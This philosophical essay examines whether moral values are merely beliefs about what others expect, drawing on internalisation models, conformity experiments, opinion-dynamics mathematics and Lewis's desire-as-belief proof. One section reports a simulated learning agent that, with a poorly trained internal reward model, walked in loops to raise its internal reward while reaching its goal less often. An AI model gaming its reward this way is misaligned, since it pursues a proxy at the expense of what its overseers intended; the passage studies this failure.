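Kelly does not choose between the four views. He thinks that a defender of the fourth could look for similar motives in other animals, or try to rule out every other source of the motive in humans. The first looks difficult, since most researchers think that only humans have the full range of behaviour associated with norms. The choice between the views has limited bearing on whether values are beliefs, because on all four, a rule can motivate someone directly once she has internalised it, whether or not she still believes that others expect her to follow it.

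Rules that start out as useful guides to the world could also become ends in themselves. Scott Alexander's *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes four levels at which people can respond to the same problem. With punishment, someone might work out which penalties would best deter crime. She might simply feel angry at wrongdoers. She might explain her anger by saying that crime puts the world out of balance until someone avenges it. Or she might hold that wrongdoers must suffer even if this prevents nothing.

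Alexander suggests that rules about sexual purity developed in a similar way, partly as protection against disease. Some people still value purity even though there are now other ways to prevent and treat infection. This history is only a conjecture, and purity rules may also have survived because people expect one another to follow them. But if the conjecture is right, people can keep a value after they lose the belief about germs that led to it, as they can when the belief was about their neighbours.

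He applies the same reasoning to concern for others, which may have begun as a way to gain allies and status. He does not think such an origin discredits a value. People who love wild landscapes may have inherited that love from ancestors who needed to find food there, but no longer needing to do so gives them no reason to pave over Yellowstone.

### Agents that kept a goal after the reward stopped

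An experiment with simulated agents shows one way internalisation could work. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) placed a learning agent on a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles. A simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. Each move forward carried a penalty of 0.045, so a trip with four such moves had a net reward of about 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22. Without the caregiver, the net reward for the same trip was −0.18.

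After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which adjusts its behaviour to get more reward, soon stopped going to the green square at all. A second agent had used the caregiver's rewards to train an internal model that predicted them. Its total reward was

$$U=R_e+P\,R_s+(1-P)\,R_i$$

where $R_e$ is the reward or cost from the environment, $R_s$ is the caregiver's reward and $R_i$ is the internal model's prediction of it. $P$ is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when not. This agent went on reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

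In another version, a second agent could reach the goal only if the first moved a boulder out of its way, and the caregiver rewarded the first agent when the second reached the goal. The agent with the internal model kept helping after the caregiver left, while the ordinary learner stopped.

Internalisation could also go wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to walk in loops that the model scored highly, so its internal reward rose while it reached the green square less often. Someone who has misunderstood what her parents wanted could likewise become increasingly devoted to the wrong thing.

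The ordinary learner's failure is unsurprising, since it no longer received any reward for the trip. The experiment shows that an internal reward can sustain a goal, but it doesn't show that people have such a reward. It is also debatable whether the second agent has a value or only a belief. $R_i$ began as a prediction of what the caregiver would reward, so a defender of the motive-plus-belief claim could say that the agent still wants to please the caregiver and is using its best estimate of how to do so.

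But an estimate should change when there is new evidence. If the caregiver had lost interest in green squares while away, the agent would not have registered the change and would have kept going to them. If the caregiver had returned and rewarded a different goal, $R_s$ would have replaced $R_i$, and the agent would probably have learned the new goal in time, though Rong and Kleiman-Weiner did not test this. The agent can keep a goal without the caregiver's approval, but it is not designed to keep that goal if the caregiver returns and rewards another.

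### A value that no longer follows the belief

If the motive-plus-belief claim is right, a person's value should change when she changes her mind about what others expect. In the earlier example, $p$ was the mother's probability that most parents thought smacking wrong. Smacking was worth $2-4p$ to her and holding back was worth $-(1-p)$, so she smacked whenever $p$ was below 0.6. The 2 was for ending a tantrum, and it was the only part of either payoff that did not depend on what other parents thought.

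Now suppose that she has internalised the rule against smacking, so that a smack also costs her $c$ in guilt, whatever anyone else thinks. She will smack only if

$$2-4p-c>-(1-p),\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p<\frac{3-c}{5}$$

If $c=1$, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If $c$ is 3 or more, she won't smack whatever she believes about the other parents. In the cottage, or once the neighbours have stopped caring, other people's regard no longer affects her choice. A smack is then worth $2-c$ and holding back is worth 0, so she refrains if $c$ is above 2.

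A mother with $c=2.5$ would therefore refrain in the cottage, but back home she would smack if she were more than 90% sure that most parents did not think it wrong. Her restraint in private shows that some of her commitment is independent of other people, but it might not survive strong pressure to smack. This fits a suggestion Kelly takes from Gavrilets and Richerson's work, that people internalise norms to different degrees.

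She may have acquired $c$ because she once believed that everyone she respected disapproved of smacking. If $c$ stays the same when she gives up that belief, the belief helps explain how she acquired $c$, but it is not part of the value she has now. So the motive-plus-belief claim could be right about how people acquire many of their values but wrong about what those values are.

A defender could reply that guilt is only the imagined disapproval of someone she admires, as Byrnes's account might suggest. If so, $c$ should fall when she learns that this person would not disapprove. A defender could also treat the wish to avoid guilt as the stable motive, but that wish is not a motive to meet other people's expectations, so this would change the claim.

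Internalisation can also preserve mistakes. A woman might grow up on a street where every parent smacked their children only because they thought the other parents approved, and become convinced that good parents smack. If an anonymous survey later showed her that hardly any of them had ever approved, she would lose one reason for smacking but might still think it right.

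## Do moral values persist without the expectation?

The woman who still thinks smacking is right, after learning that her old neighbours never approved of it, seems to have a value that no longer depends on what they expect. Defenders of the motive-plus-belief claim have to explain such cases away. Their argument has three premises:

1. People's moral conduct and attitudes shift when their expectations shift.
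2. A stable motive to meet expectations, combined with changed beliefs about what others expect, explains the shift.
3. Once we have explained the shift, nothing is left over that requires a further moral value.

The first premise has good support. The Saudi husbands changed their conduct when they learned what their neighbours thought, and Deutchman and colleagues found that people judged a behaviour more moral after hearing that it was common. There are exceptions, such as the Americans whose attitudes to same-sex marriage stayed the same while their estimates of public support rose. The second premise is plausible in many cases, though people may also change their minds because they take others' agreement as evidence, without wanting to please anyone.

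The third premise does not follow from the other two. Suppose a mother hates hurting her son but has smacked him for years because she fears gossip. She learns that the neighbours no longer care either way, and she stops. Her new belief about the neighbours explains when she stopped, but not why she chose to stop once neither choice would cause gossip. Her concern for her son explains that choice, but a study that looks only at what changed could easily miss this concern because it was there all along. A proper test needs cases where the social expectation is absent or conflicts with the value.

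### Wrong even if the teacher allows it

The psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg thought that small children see morality as a set of rules that adults impose. For Kohlberg, a young child understands a wrong act as little more than one that people punish. Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel doubted this and devised a test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes. A researcher tells a child about a pupil who pushes another off a swing, or one who wears pyjamas to school. The researcher then asks whether this was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it or if it happened in another school or country, and why.

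Many studies used this test between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Children typically said hitting and stealing would be wrong whatever the rules were, and gave the harm as their reason. They thought chewing gum in class or calling a teacher by her first name was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Most children drew the distinction by age four.

If moral values were only a wish to meet expectations, a child should stop objecting to hitting once she is told nobody minds. But Turiel's questions remove only the school's disapproval. A child who says hitting would be wrong even if the principal allowed it may be thinking of her parents, who would still mind.

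Turiel's explanation is that the child sees the victim's pain, compares the event with one in which nobody gets hurt, and infers that people ought not to hit each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this leaves a lot out. His account does not explain why the child prefers the other child to be unhurt, and the "ought" does not follow from that preference alone. But if she does have this preference, it already looks like a concern for someone else that doesn't depend on rules.

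In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) pointed out that researchers had tested only playground harms, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They recruited 1,635 adults online and gave each of them one pair of scenarios. In one pair, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children, and the law and her principal forbid spanking in one version but allow it in the other.

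| Act | "OK" when not prohibited | "OK" when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing commandos in interrogation training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

These figures are a serious problem for the generalisation that people judge harmful acts wrong whatever the authorities say, but less of a problem for the idea that some people do. More than half of the participants rejected spanking even when both the law and the principal allowed it, and 86% rejected hair-pulling. In the prohibited versions, a teacher who spanks a boy also disobeys the law and her principal, so some participants may have objected only to the disobedience. The interpretation of the study is still disputed. Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza criticised its argument, and three of its authors replied in *On the Morality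 of Harm*.

Another pair of scenarios came closer to removing everyone's disapproval. Participants read that 300 years ago no law forbade whipping sailors and almost everyone thought it an appropriate punishment. Many of them accepted a whipping on a ship of that time but not on a modern one. But only 11% accepted slavery in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7% in the American South, even though it had been an ordinary part of life in both.

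Other researchers have found that people also treat some apparently harmless acts as wrong regardless of authority. In an experiment by Nichols, participants said that a dinner guest should not spit in his water before drinking it, even if the hosts allow it. When Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71% of participants thought that the other guests suffered from it, so harm may explain the result. But Berniūnas and colleagues found the same pattern for acts that the participants themselves called harmless. Whether harm explains the pattern matters for Turiel, who defined morality by harm, justice and rights, but it matters less here because a value that doesn't depend on expectations counts against the third premise either way.

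All these studies are limited because their stories change what people expect of the teacher or the ship's officer, but not what anyone expects of the participant. For example, an American who condemns Roman slavery is still saying what her own friends would want her to say.

### Convictions under pressure from a group

In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the error in about a third of the trials. Later researchers replaced the lines with moral questions, so that participants' companions disagreed with them about what was right.

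Skitka (2021) reviews research on moral convictions, which are attitudes that people see as grounded in a basic distinction between right and wrong, and calls them "comparatively immune to authority or peer influence". An earlier experiment, reported in *Opposing torture* (Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka, 2012), gives this claim less support. The researchers selected students who opposed using techniques such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists. Each student later joined what seemed to be an online group, whose other four members were fictitious, and gave an opinion last. For some students all four supported torture, and for the rest one of the four slightly opposed it. The students then pressed a button that they thought disconnected them from the group, and gave their opinion again in private.

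On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to 3 (strongly support), the 163 students' average rating rose from −2.28 to −0.20 in front of the group, and was still −0.23 in private. In front of the group, 80% of the students expressed less opposition than they had at the start, 17% expressed the same amount and 2% expressed more.

Moral conviction helped students resist, but only slightly. Each extra point on a five-point scale of conviction was associated with 0.32 points less movement, and conviction explained only 2% of the variation in their answers after controlling for other influences. By this estimate, a student with the strongest possible conviction would still have moved by about 1.7 points. Having one ally in the group reduced movement by 0.86 points, more than one extra point of conviction did.

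The experiment had no comparison group free from pressure. Since it included only students who opposed torture, some would probably have drifted towards the middle when asked a second time, even without pressure. This drift cannot explain the effect of the ally. The private answers are harder to interpret because students gave them moments after the public ones and still expected to meet the group in person, so they may just have been trying to stay consistent with what they had said publicly.

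Aramovich and colleagues also describe earlier studies by Hornsey and colleagues, in which students with strong moral convictions became keener to speak out after learning that most students at their university disagreed with them. In the 2007 study, however, the effect appeared only in what students said they would do, not in what they did.

For *Moral conformity in a digital world*, Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024) sent 103 students in Poland 20 short descriptions of people and asked whether each person was mainly good or mainly bad. About two weeks later, each student answered again, this time aloud and face to face, after three actors who always contradicted the student's first answer. The students changed 43% of their answers. One description was of a woman who spanks her child with a spatula for getting bad grades, and 42 of 102 students changed their verdict on her. When 138 British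 students did the same task with avatars in virtual reality, only 24 changed their verdict on her. It made no significant difference whether they thought people or an AI controlled the avatars.

In the face-to-face version, students changed 32% of their answers about people who hurt others, and between 46% and 52% of those about unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect or impurity. Answers about harm may not be especially resistant to pressure, though, because students changed only 36% of their answers about ordinary bad manners, such as talking loudly on the phone in a cinema, which is not significantly different from 32%. Bocian and colleagues also chose behaviour that people judge only moderately wrong, and they had no control group to show how many answers would have changed without pressure.

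In *Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn, 2023), half of the 120 participants answered moral dilemmas alone on a video call, and the others answered after four actors. The actors' answers had a statistically significant effect in four of the eight main dilemmas, where they shifted responses by 15 to 18 percentage points. For example, nobody who answered alone thought it appropriate for a doctor to take a healthy man's organs against his will to save five patients, but 15% did after the four actors had said yes.

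Small children conform too, but less on moral questions than on conventional ones. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016) showed this with 132 preschoolers, under four years old on average, who heard two peers give immoral or unconventional answers. Adults show a similar difference. In *Conformorality*, Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012) found that people conform even on moral norms, particularly when others are physically or socially present. According to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, participants in that study conformed more on social norms and norms of decency than on moral ones.

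People may also agree to verdicts in a group that they do not accept themselves. *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2021) found that groups that discussed moral dilemmas reached more utilitarian verdicts than individuals did, but the discussion did not change the members' own judgements.

These experiments are consistent with the first premise and contradict the idea that moral convictions are immune to pressure. They offer less support for the third premise. The students who gave way on torture may have wanted acceptance, or they may have thought that four people who disagreed with them knew something they didn't. In the second case, they could have cared about suffering as much as before. The 85% who refused to take the man's organs are just as hard to classify, because four strangers on a video call hardly make up anyone's reference network. None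 of these experiments checked whether the changed answers lasted. If a student opposed torture again by the following week, her temporary change would be poor evidence that her values consist of other people's expectations.

### Opinion that follows the arguments

Social expectations are better at explaining why people's moral values change together than why they change in a particular direction. Moral argument theory, which Strimling, Eriksson and their colleagues developed, offers an explanation of the direction.

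The idea goes back to Eriksson and Strimling's (2015) *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*. They propose that an argument succeeds if it resonates with values the audience already has. Arguments about harm and fairness resonate with nearly everyone, while those about authority, loyalty and purity resonate mainly with conservatives. A position supported by most of the harm and fairness arguments can therefore win converts among both liberals and conservatives, while its rival can win them mainly among conservatives.

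A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let $x_t$ be the share of people who hold the position in year $t$. Each year, arguments convert a fraction $a$ of its opponents and a fraction $b$ of its supporters:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+a(1-x_t)-b\,x_t$$

The share of supporters stops changing at $a/(a+b)$. Suppose 20% of both liberals and conservatives begin as supporters, and $a$ is 0.06 for both. If $b$ is 0.01 for liberals and 0.04 for conservatives, support will rise to 86% among liberals and 60% among conservatives, even though nobody in this version cares what others think.

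The theory fits several American trends. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* reports that, across 74 issues, opinion moved faster the more strongly a position was connected to harm and fairness. Support for gay rights grew quickly because arguments for it concern fairness, while those against it concern authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia and on banning pornography has moved slowly because both sides have powerful arguments. In a conference abstract, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues add that opinion on abortion has barely moved.

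Hindsight can make an explanation of past trends look better than it is. If researchers ask people today which side of the gay rights debate fairness arguments support, the answers may partly reflect which side won. But the team cannot assign fairness arguments to whichever side is winning. Strimling told Nautilus that people can stretch a position only a little to fit other arguments, and that "you're kind of stuck with the arguments that fit your position". The team has also published predictions of how opinion on the 74 issues will change, and these will be a better test of the explanation.

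An experiment supports the assumption about who finds which arguments persuasive. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 Americans short arguments on nine issues, including military spending and health care. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments based on care and fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while those based on loyalty, authority and tradition persuaded only conservatives.

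Survey data on discussion are more mixed. The process depends on people talking about the issues, as Strimling also said in Nautilus' *The Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism*, so those who talk more should have changed their opinions more. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) looked for this in two large American surveys, one covering 81 issues and the other 27. Liberals who often discussed politics were more likely to hold liberal opinions, but among conservatives, discussion and opinion had little association. This may be because conservatives hear arguments that push them in both directions, but the liberals' result might also arise because liberals mostly talk to each other.

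In moral argument theory, as in the motive-plus-belief claim, people's ends can stay fixed while their opinions change. But the fixed ends in this theory are concerns about harm and fairness, which are the kind of moral values that, according to the third premise, we can do without. A defender could answer that people accept arguments about harm only because they expect others to admire them for it. An experimenter could test this by giving people the same arguments while varying what they believe their friends think of the arguments. If the arguments were equally persuasive either way, the defender's answer would be wrong.

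### Reformers and the audiences they answer to

Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in colonial Pennsylvania, denounced other Quakers for keeping slaves until they expelled him in 1738. Someone who wanted above all to meet his community's expectations would have stopped long before that. The usual reply is that a reformer like Lay is trying to meet the expectations of another audience, such as a few distant allies, God, or people not yet born.

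When the other audience is real, the reply may well be correct, and we can check it. A mother in 1950s New Zealand might refuse to smack her children although her family, friends and neighbours all smack theirs. She may belong to a small circle of parents who have read the same books. A researcher could ask her whose opinion matters to her, and later find out whether her view changes if those parents change theirs.

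It is harder to test whether moral values depend on the expectations of an imagined audience, because a person's belief about what that audience expects may come from her own moral view. If she decided that smacking is cruel and then concluded that God must hate it, her view can't consist of a belief about God's disapproval. Beliefs about real people's opinions often come from one's own view too, as they did in the collective-risk games, but only real people can correct such a belief by disagreeing.

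The Quakers who kept slaves worshipped the same God as Lay, so the audience alone cannot explain why they disagreed with him. Lay had seen how planters treated slaves in Barbados. A defender of the model could say that this taught him something about what God expects, but it seems simpler to say that the cruelty appalled him.

The reply therefore keeps the claim falsifiable only if its defenders can identify the audience without inferring it from the conviction. Otherwise the third premise is true by definition. The same problem arises with the participants in Spain and China who hardly ever revised their personal norms, because nobody asked them whose opinion they cared about.

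The existence of reformers is not necessarily evidence of moral values either, because some people enjoy being in the minority. A campaigner who enjoys it should lose interest once others agree with her, whereas one who cares about children would be delighted.

Nick Bostrom's *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), a draft set of numbered propositions, allows for reformers without assuming that they answer to an imagined audience. In Bostrom's account, morality begins with something close to the motive-plus-belief claim. People build an internal model that warns them when they are about to treat someone in a way that would anger that person or that person's friends. Predicting how people would react after correcting their obvious errors is more useful than predicting their first reactions, because someone who faces blame can often defend herself by pointing out a mistake her accusers have made.

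A mother could therefore feel obliged not to smack even though everyone around her approves of smacking. She may think they approve only because they believe smacking teaches self-discipline, and that they would condemn it if they knew it did not. Bostrom expects people to occasionally feel obliged to do what will make them unpopular.

This suggests a better version of the motive-plus-belief claim, in which people want to meet the expectations that others would have if they knew the relevant facts. We can still test this version. Suppose the mother learned that her neighbours had read all the evidence and still approved of smacking. If she went on thinking it wrong, the improved version would fail for her too. A defender could then say that the neighbours would agree with her after a million years of reflection, but nobody could check that. Bostrom thinks such distant idealisations are usually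 no help in modelling a community's norms, because the people who condemn you will not have reflected for that long.

Bostrom does not accept the third premise. He thinks people can give a norm final value, so that they follow it for its own sake in addition to any social reasons. This could happen through a process he calls "intrinsification", in which people come to value for itself something that reliably leads to reward, though there may be other ways. People may give final value to a norm they mistakenly think their community holds, or to one they know it does not. The draft offers no experiments, so it shows how a reformer's value could arise from concern about other people's anger, but not that it does arise this way.

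He is less optimistic than Strimling about how reform spreads. He describes a process he calls norm invasion, in which a small group adopts a norm and spreads it by blaming people who break it. Appealing to norms that people already hold helps, but is usually not enough. People also have to see that they would be better off supporting the change than resisting it, perhaps because support makes them look good. On this view, the first reformer may have a value that her followers lack. Granovetter's town likewise needed one parent with a threshold of zero, and the other parents' conduct can't explain why that parent stopped.

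### Finding out which values are one's own

Someone who gives up a value when her surroundings change may say that she never really had it. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell discuss similar remarks. People say "I thought I wanted X, but then I tried it", or that what they pursued for years was more a social script than their own values. From such remarks, they infer that people have beliefs about their own values, and revise those beliefs as they revise others.

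They suggest that the evidence comes from the brain's reward signals, and give the example of eating escamoles, a Mexican dish. You enjoy the taste, so you conclude that escamoles are good. Then you learn that they are ant larvae, feel disgusted, and lower your estimate. On reflection, you decide that the disgust comes from an automatic aversion to insects and is weak evidence of what you value, so you raise your estimate again.

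The same reasoning could expose a social script. Suppose a mother assigns a probability of 0.5 to valuing strictness for its own sake. She is strict in front of friends who admire it, and feels proud. The probability of feeling proud is 0.9 if she values strictness, but 0.8 even if she does not, because their admiration is pleasant in itself. Her confidence therefore rises only to 0.53. Later she is strict when nobody else is there, and feels no pride. The probability of feeling no pride is 0.2 if she values strictness and 0.8 if she does not, so her confidence falls to 0.22.

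Neither her friends' opinions nor her values have changed. She has only learned that what she took for a value was a wish for their admiration. The motive-plus-belief claim is then right about her strictness. But the same method could give the opposite answer about her son. If seeing him cry hurts her just as much when nobody is watching, she has evidence that she cares about him for his own sake.

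Wentworth and Lorell therefore assume that these beliefs are about something. They describe a person's values as a structure in the mind, distinct from what she says she wants, what she chooses and what gives her pleasure. Their main evidence for this structure is the way people talk, which is fairly weak evidence because "I thought I wanted it" may just be a tactful way to say that one's wants have changed. Their view does not require wanting something to be the same as believing it good, an idea the philosopher David Lewis challenged with a well-known proof.

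Reward is also not independent evidence if Byrnes is right that much of it comes from other people's approval, real or imagined. The mother might dismiss strictness as a social script because her new friends look down on it, and feel proud of having seen through it. To tell whether this happened, we would need to know whether her pride in being strict had already faded when she was alone, before she met them.

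## Two formal limits on reducing values to beliefs

Suppose the mother's values are only beliefs about what other parents think right. That could be true of her, but it is harder to see how it could be true of everyone on her street. If there were only two parents and it were true of both, then for her, thinking smacking wrong would just mean believing that the other parent thinks it wrong. For the other parent, it would just mean believing that she thinks it wrong, and so on. The chain would never reach anyone's view of smacking itself.

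### Three parents who copy one another

Let Ada, Ben and Cleo each have a number from 0 to 10 for how wrong they think smacking is, and let each adopt the average of the other two:

$$x_A=\frac{x_B+x_C}{2},\qquad x_B=\frac{x_A+x_C}{2},\qquad x_C=\frac{x_A+x_B}{2}$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $x_A-x_B=(x_B-x_A)/2$, which is possible only if $x_A=x_B$. By the same reasoning, $x_C$ equals both. Any shared number satisfies the equations, so the three parents could all stay at 0, at 10 or at 6.3.

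This is not contradictory. People accept paper money because others accept it, and the groups in Centola's experiment could have settled on almost any name for a face. But if moral values worked the same way, neighbours' beliefs about one another could not explain why they condemn smacking instead of praising it.

One possible explanation is the street's history. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced a model of how a group comes to agree. As Wolitzky (2022) explains in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and her neighbours' opinions, and the weights never change:

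$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$, and each person's weights add up to 1.

Suppose Ada starts at 0, Ben at 3 and Cleo at 9. If each keeps adopting the average of the other two, their views become 6, 4.5 and 1.5, then 3, 3.75 and 5.25, and eventually settle at 4, the average of their starting points. Now suppose that Ben and Cleo look up to Ada, who mostly trusts herself:

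| | Weight on Ada | Weight on Ben | Weight on Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cleo | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

To find out where they end up, we need each person's overall influence $s$. Ada's influence is the sum of the weights that all three give her, each multiplied by the influence of the person who gives it:

$$s_A=0.8s_A+0.4s_B+0.4s_C$$

The three influences add up to 1, so $s_A=2/3$, and Ben and Cleo have 1/6 each. The group will settle at $\tfrac23(0)+\tfrac16(3)+\tfrac16(9)=2$. If Ada had started at 9 and Cleo at 0, it would have settled at 6.5. So the same three opinions in the same network can lead to mild or fairly strong disapproval, depending on who starts with which opinion.

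Opinions in this model can also cycle forever without reaching agreement, according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018). If Ada copies Ben, Ben copies Cleo and Cleo copies Ada, their views of 0, 3 and 9 become 3, 9 and 0, then 9, 0 and 3, before returning to 0, 3 and 9.

When DeGroot's model does predict a definite value, the starting opinions and the weights determine that value. Under the identity claim, Cleo's original 9 was only a belief about what others thought, so we would still have to ask where their opinions came from.

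### An anchor outside the circle

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed DeGroot's model in 1990 by letting people keep some attachment to their first opinion. In the version that Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) give in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, each person's view changes as follows:

$$x_i(t+1)=a_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)+(1-a_i)\,x_i(0)$$

The number $a_i$ is her susceptibility to others. At 1 she behaves as in DeGroot's model, and at 0 she never changes her mind.

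Let all three parents have a susceptibility of 0.5, start at 0, 3 and 9 again, and give equal weight to the other two. Once their views stop changing,

$$x_A=\tfrac14(x_B+x_C),\quad x_B=\tfrac14(x_A+x_C)+1.5,\quad x_C=\tfrac14(x_A+x_B)+4.5$$

Adding the equations shows that the three views total 12, so $x_A=\tfrac14(12-x_A)$, which gives $x_A=2.4$. Ben's view is 3.6 and Cleo's is 6. The three have moved closer together without agreeing, which Tomašev and colleagues describe as the typical result.

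No other combination is stable. If a campaign persuaded all three parents to move to 10, their views would fall to 5, 6.5 and 9.5 in the next round and eventually return to 2.4, 3.6 and 6. Without the anchors, they would have stayed at 10.

One anchored person can determine where the whole group ends up. Suppose only Ada has an anchor, at 0, and she gives it a weight of 0.05. Ben and Cleo can stop changing only when they agree with her, and she can then stop only when $x_A=0.95x_A+0.05(0)$, which means at 0. So all three slowly move to 0, even though only Ada's views depend on anything besides what others think. A small weight on material payoff had the same effect in Gavrilets's model.

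An anchor in the Friedkin-Johnsen model need not be a prejudice, although *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) associates the model with "prejudiced" people. The anchor could be a parent's concern for a child's pain, which would be an expectation-independent value, but it could also be her interest in a quiet house or a rule she internalised from her own parents. Tomašev and colleagues use a moving anchor to represent the influence of a personal AI assistant. The mathematics requires some influence from outside the parents' current beliefs about one another, but that influence need not be a moral value.

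Both models also assume that everyone knows what the others think. In these models, the Saudi husbands would have responded to their neighbours' real opinions, not to their mistaken guesses. Suppose that all three parents have an anchor of 10 and a susceptibility of 0.5, but each believes that the other two are at 2. Each will then hold a view of $0.5(2)+0.5(10)=6$. If they learned each other's actual views, they would move to 8, then 9, and gradually approach 10. The identity claim rules out such mistakes, as it rules out pluralistic ignorance.

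### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

The identity claim also treats a value as a kind of belief, but David Lewis's proof is meant to show that a desire, at least, cannot be a belief. This problem would remain even if something did determine what people expect.

In *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted in 1999), Lewis defends the view, which he calls Humean, that we are moved entirely by desire and that beliefs only guide us to what we want. In his example, your philosophy department must choose between two candidates. Neiss is your affable old friend. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, so it looks as if a belief has moved you against all your desires. Lewis replies that you also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, which moved you without enthusiasm.

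His opponents could say that this cold desire is nothing more than the belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis put their view into the language of decision theory. Let $C(A)$ be a rational person's credence in a proposition $A$, meaning how probable she thinks it is. Let $V(A)$ be how much she desires that $A$ be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $A^\circ$ be the proposition that $A$ is good. The desire-as-belief thesis is that, for every $A$,

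$$V(A)=C(A^\circ)$$

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, set out the simpler proof that Lewis published in 1996. It can be put in five steps:

1. Assume that $V(A)=C(A^\circ)$.
2. This must still hold after she learns that $A$ is true. Her new desire for $A$ is then $V_A(A)=C(A^\circ\mid A)$.
3. Learning that $A$ is true does not change how much she desires it, so $V_A(A)=V(A)$. This premise is called invariance.
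4. It follows that $C(A^\circ\mid A)=C(A^\circ)$. She must treat the truth of $A$ and its goodness as independent.
5. But she can learn something that makes them dependent, and the thesis then fails.

For example, let $A$ be the proposition that the parents on her street have stopped smacking. $A$ may be true or false, and good or not good, and she gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. She then learns that at least one of $A$ and $A^\circ$ is true. This rules out the combination in which $A$ is false and not good, and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Her credence in $A^\circ$ is now 2/3, but her credence in $A^\circ$ given $A$ is still 1/2. She should desire $A$ to degree 2/3 according to step 1, but to degree 1/2 according to steps 2 and 3.

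Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, explains why invariance holds. In the decision theory that Lewis used, a person's desire for $A$ is the average value she assigns to the complete outcomes in which $A$ is true, weighted by their probabilities given $A$. Learning $A$ leaves these conditional probabilities unchanged. It can therefore change her desire for $A$ only if she comes to value the outcomes differently, which would mean that her ends had changed.

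### From what is good to what others expect

We can apply the argument to the identity claim by replacing "$A$ is good" with "others expect $A$", or $E$ for short. Neither Lewis nor the critics discussed here make this substitution, but the proof never uses the meaning of "good". Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the thesis does not settle what $A^\circ$ means. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) add in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* that the argument, if it worked, would also refute a version in which $A^\circ$ means that $A$ satisfies the person's own desires. The substitution also requires assuming that someone who values a thing morally desires it to the same degree.

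The problem arises sooner with $E$ in place of $A^\circ$, because people infer what others think is right from what those others do. Suppose the mother has the following credences.

| | They think parents ought to stop ($E$) | They think parents ought to smack |
|---|---|---|
| They have stopped smacking ($A$) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| They still smack | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Her credence in $E$ is 0.5, but it would rise to 0.8 if she learned that the parents had stopped. Step 4 requires these two numbers to be equal. In Lewis's original version, someone's credences might satisfy step 4 at first and violate it only after unusual news. Here the mother violates it from the start because she treats conduct as evidence of opinion.

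If valuing something were the same as believing that others expect it, the two would be the same in everyone, including any perfectly rational person. Defenders of the identity claim therefore cannot rely on the fact that real people are not perfectly rational.

### How the replies fare

Bradley and List show that the desire-as-belief thesis and invariance are compatible if we separate facts from evaluations. In their construction, a person can learn any purely factual proposition without changing her credence in any purely evaluative one. Steps 1 to 4 can then all hold, and the news that would make them fail, "$A$ or $A^\circ$", does not count as purely factual. Williams similarly doubts that every possible update is a coherent way of learning something.

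This defence does not work for the identity claim, because whether the neighbours think that parents ought to stop smacking is an ordinary fact about the neighbours, and the mother can learn about it from other facts. Even the odd piece of news makes sense in this version, since a friend might tell her that the parents on her street have either stopped smacking or feel that they should.

Bradley and List also suggest giving up invariance. If the truth of $A$ is evidence about whether $A$ is desirable, we should expect someone's desire for $A$ to change when she learns that $A$ is true. This helps the identity claim. The mother would value the end of smacking at 0.5 before she knew that the parents had stopped, and at 0.8 afterwards, which fits what Deutchman and colleagues found. But her ends would then no longer stay fixed while her beliefs change, and keeping them fixed was the attraction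 of explaining values by beliefs.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject invariance for a different reason. They interpret desire as how welcome a piece of news would be, and someone who is already almost certain of surviving the day will not be excited to learn that she will. This reason supports the identity claim less, because once the mother knows that the parents have stopped, the news can no longer please her, but her belief that they think it right to stop has become stronger.

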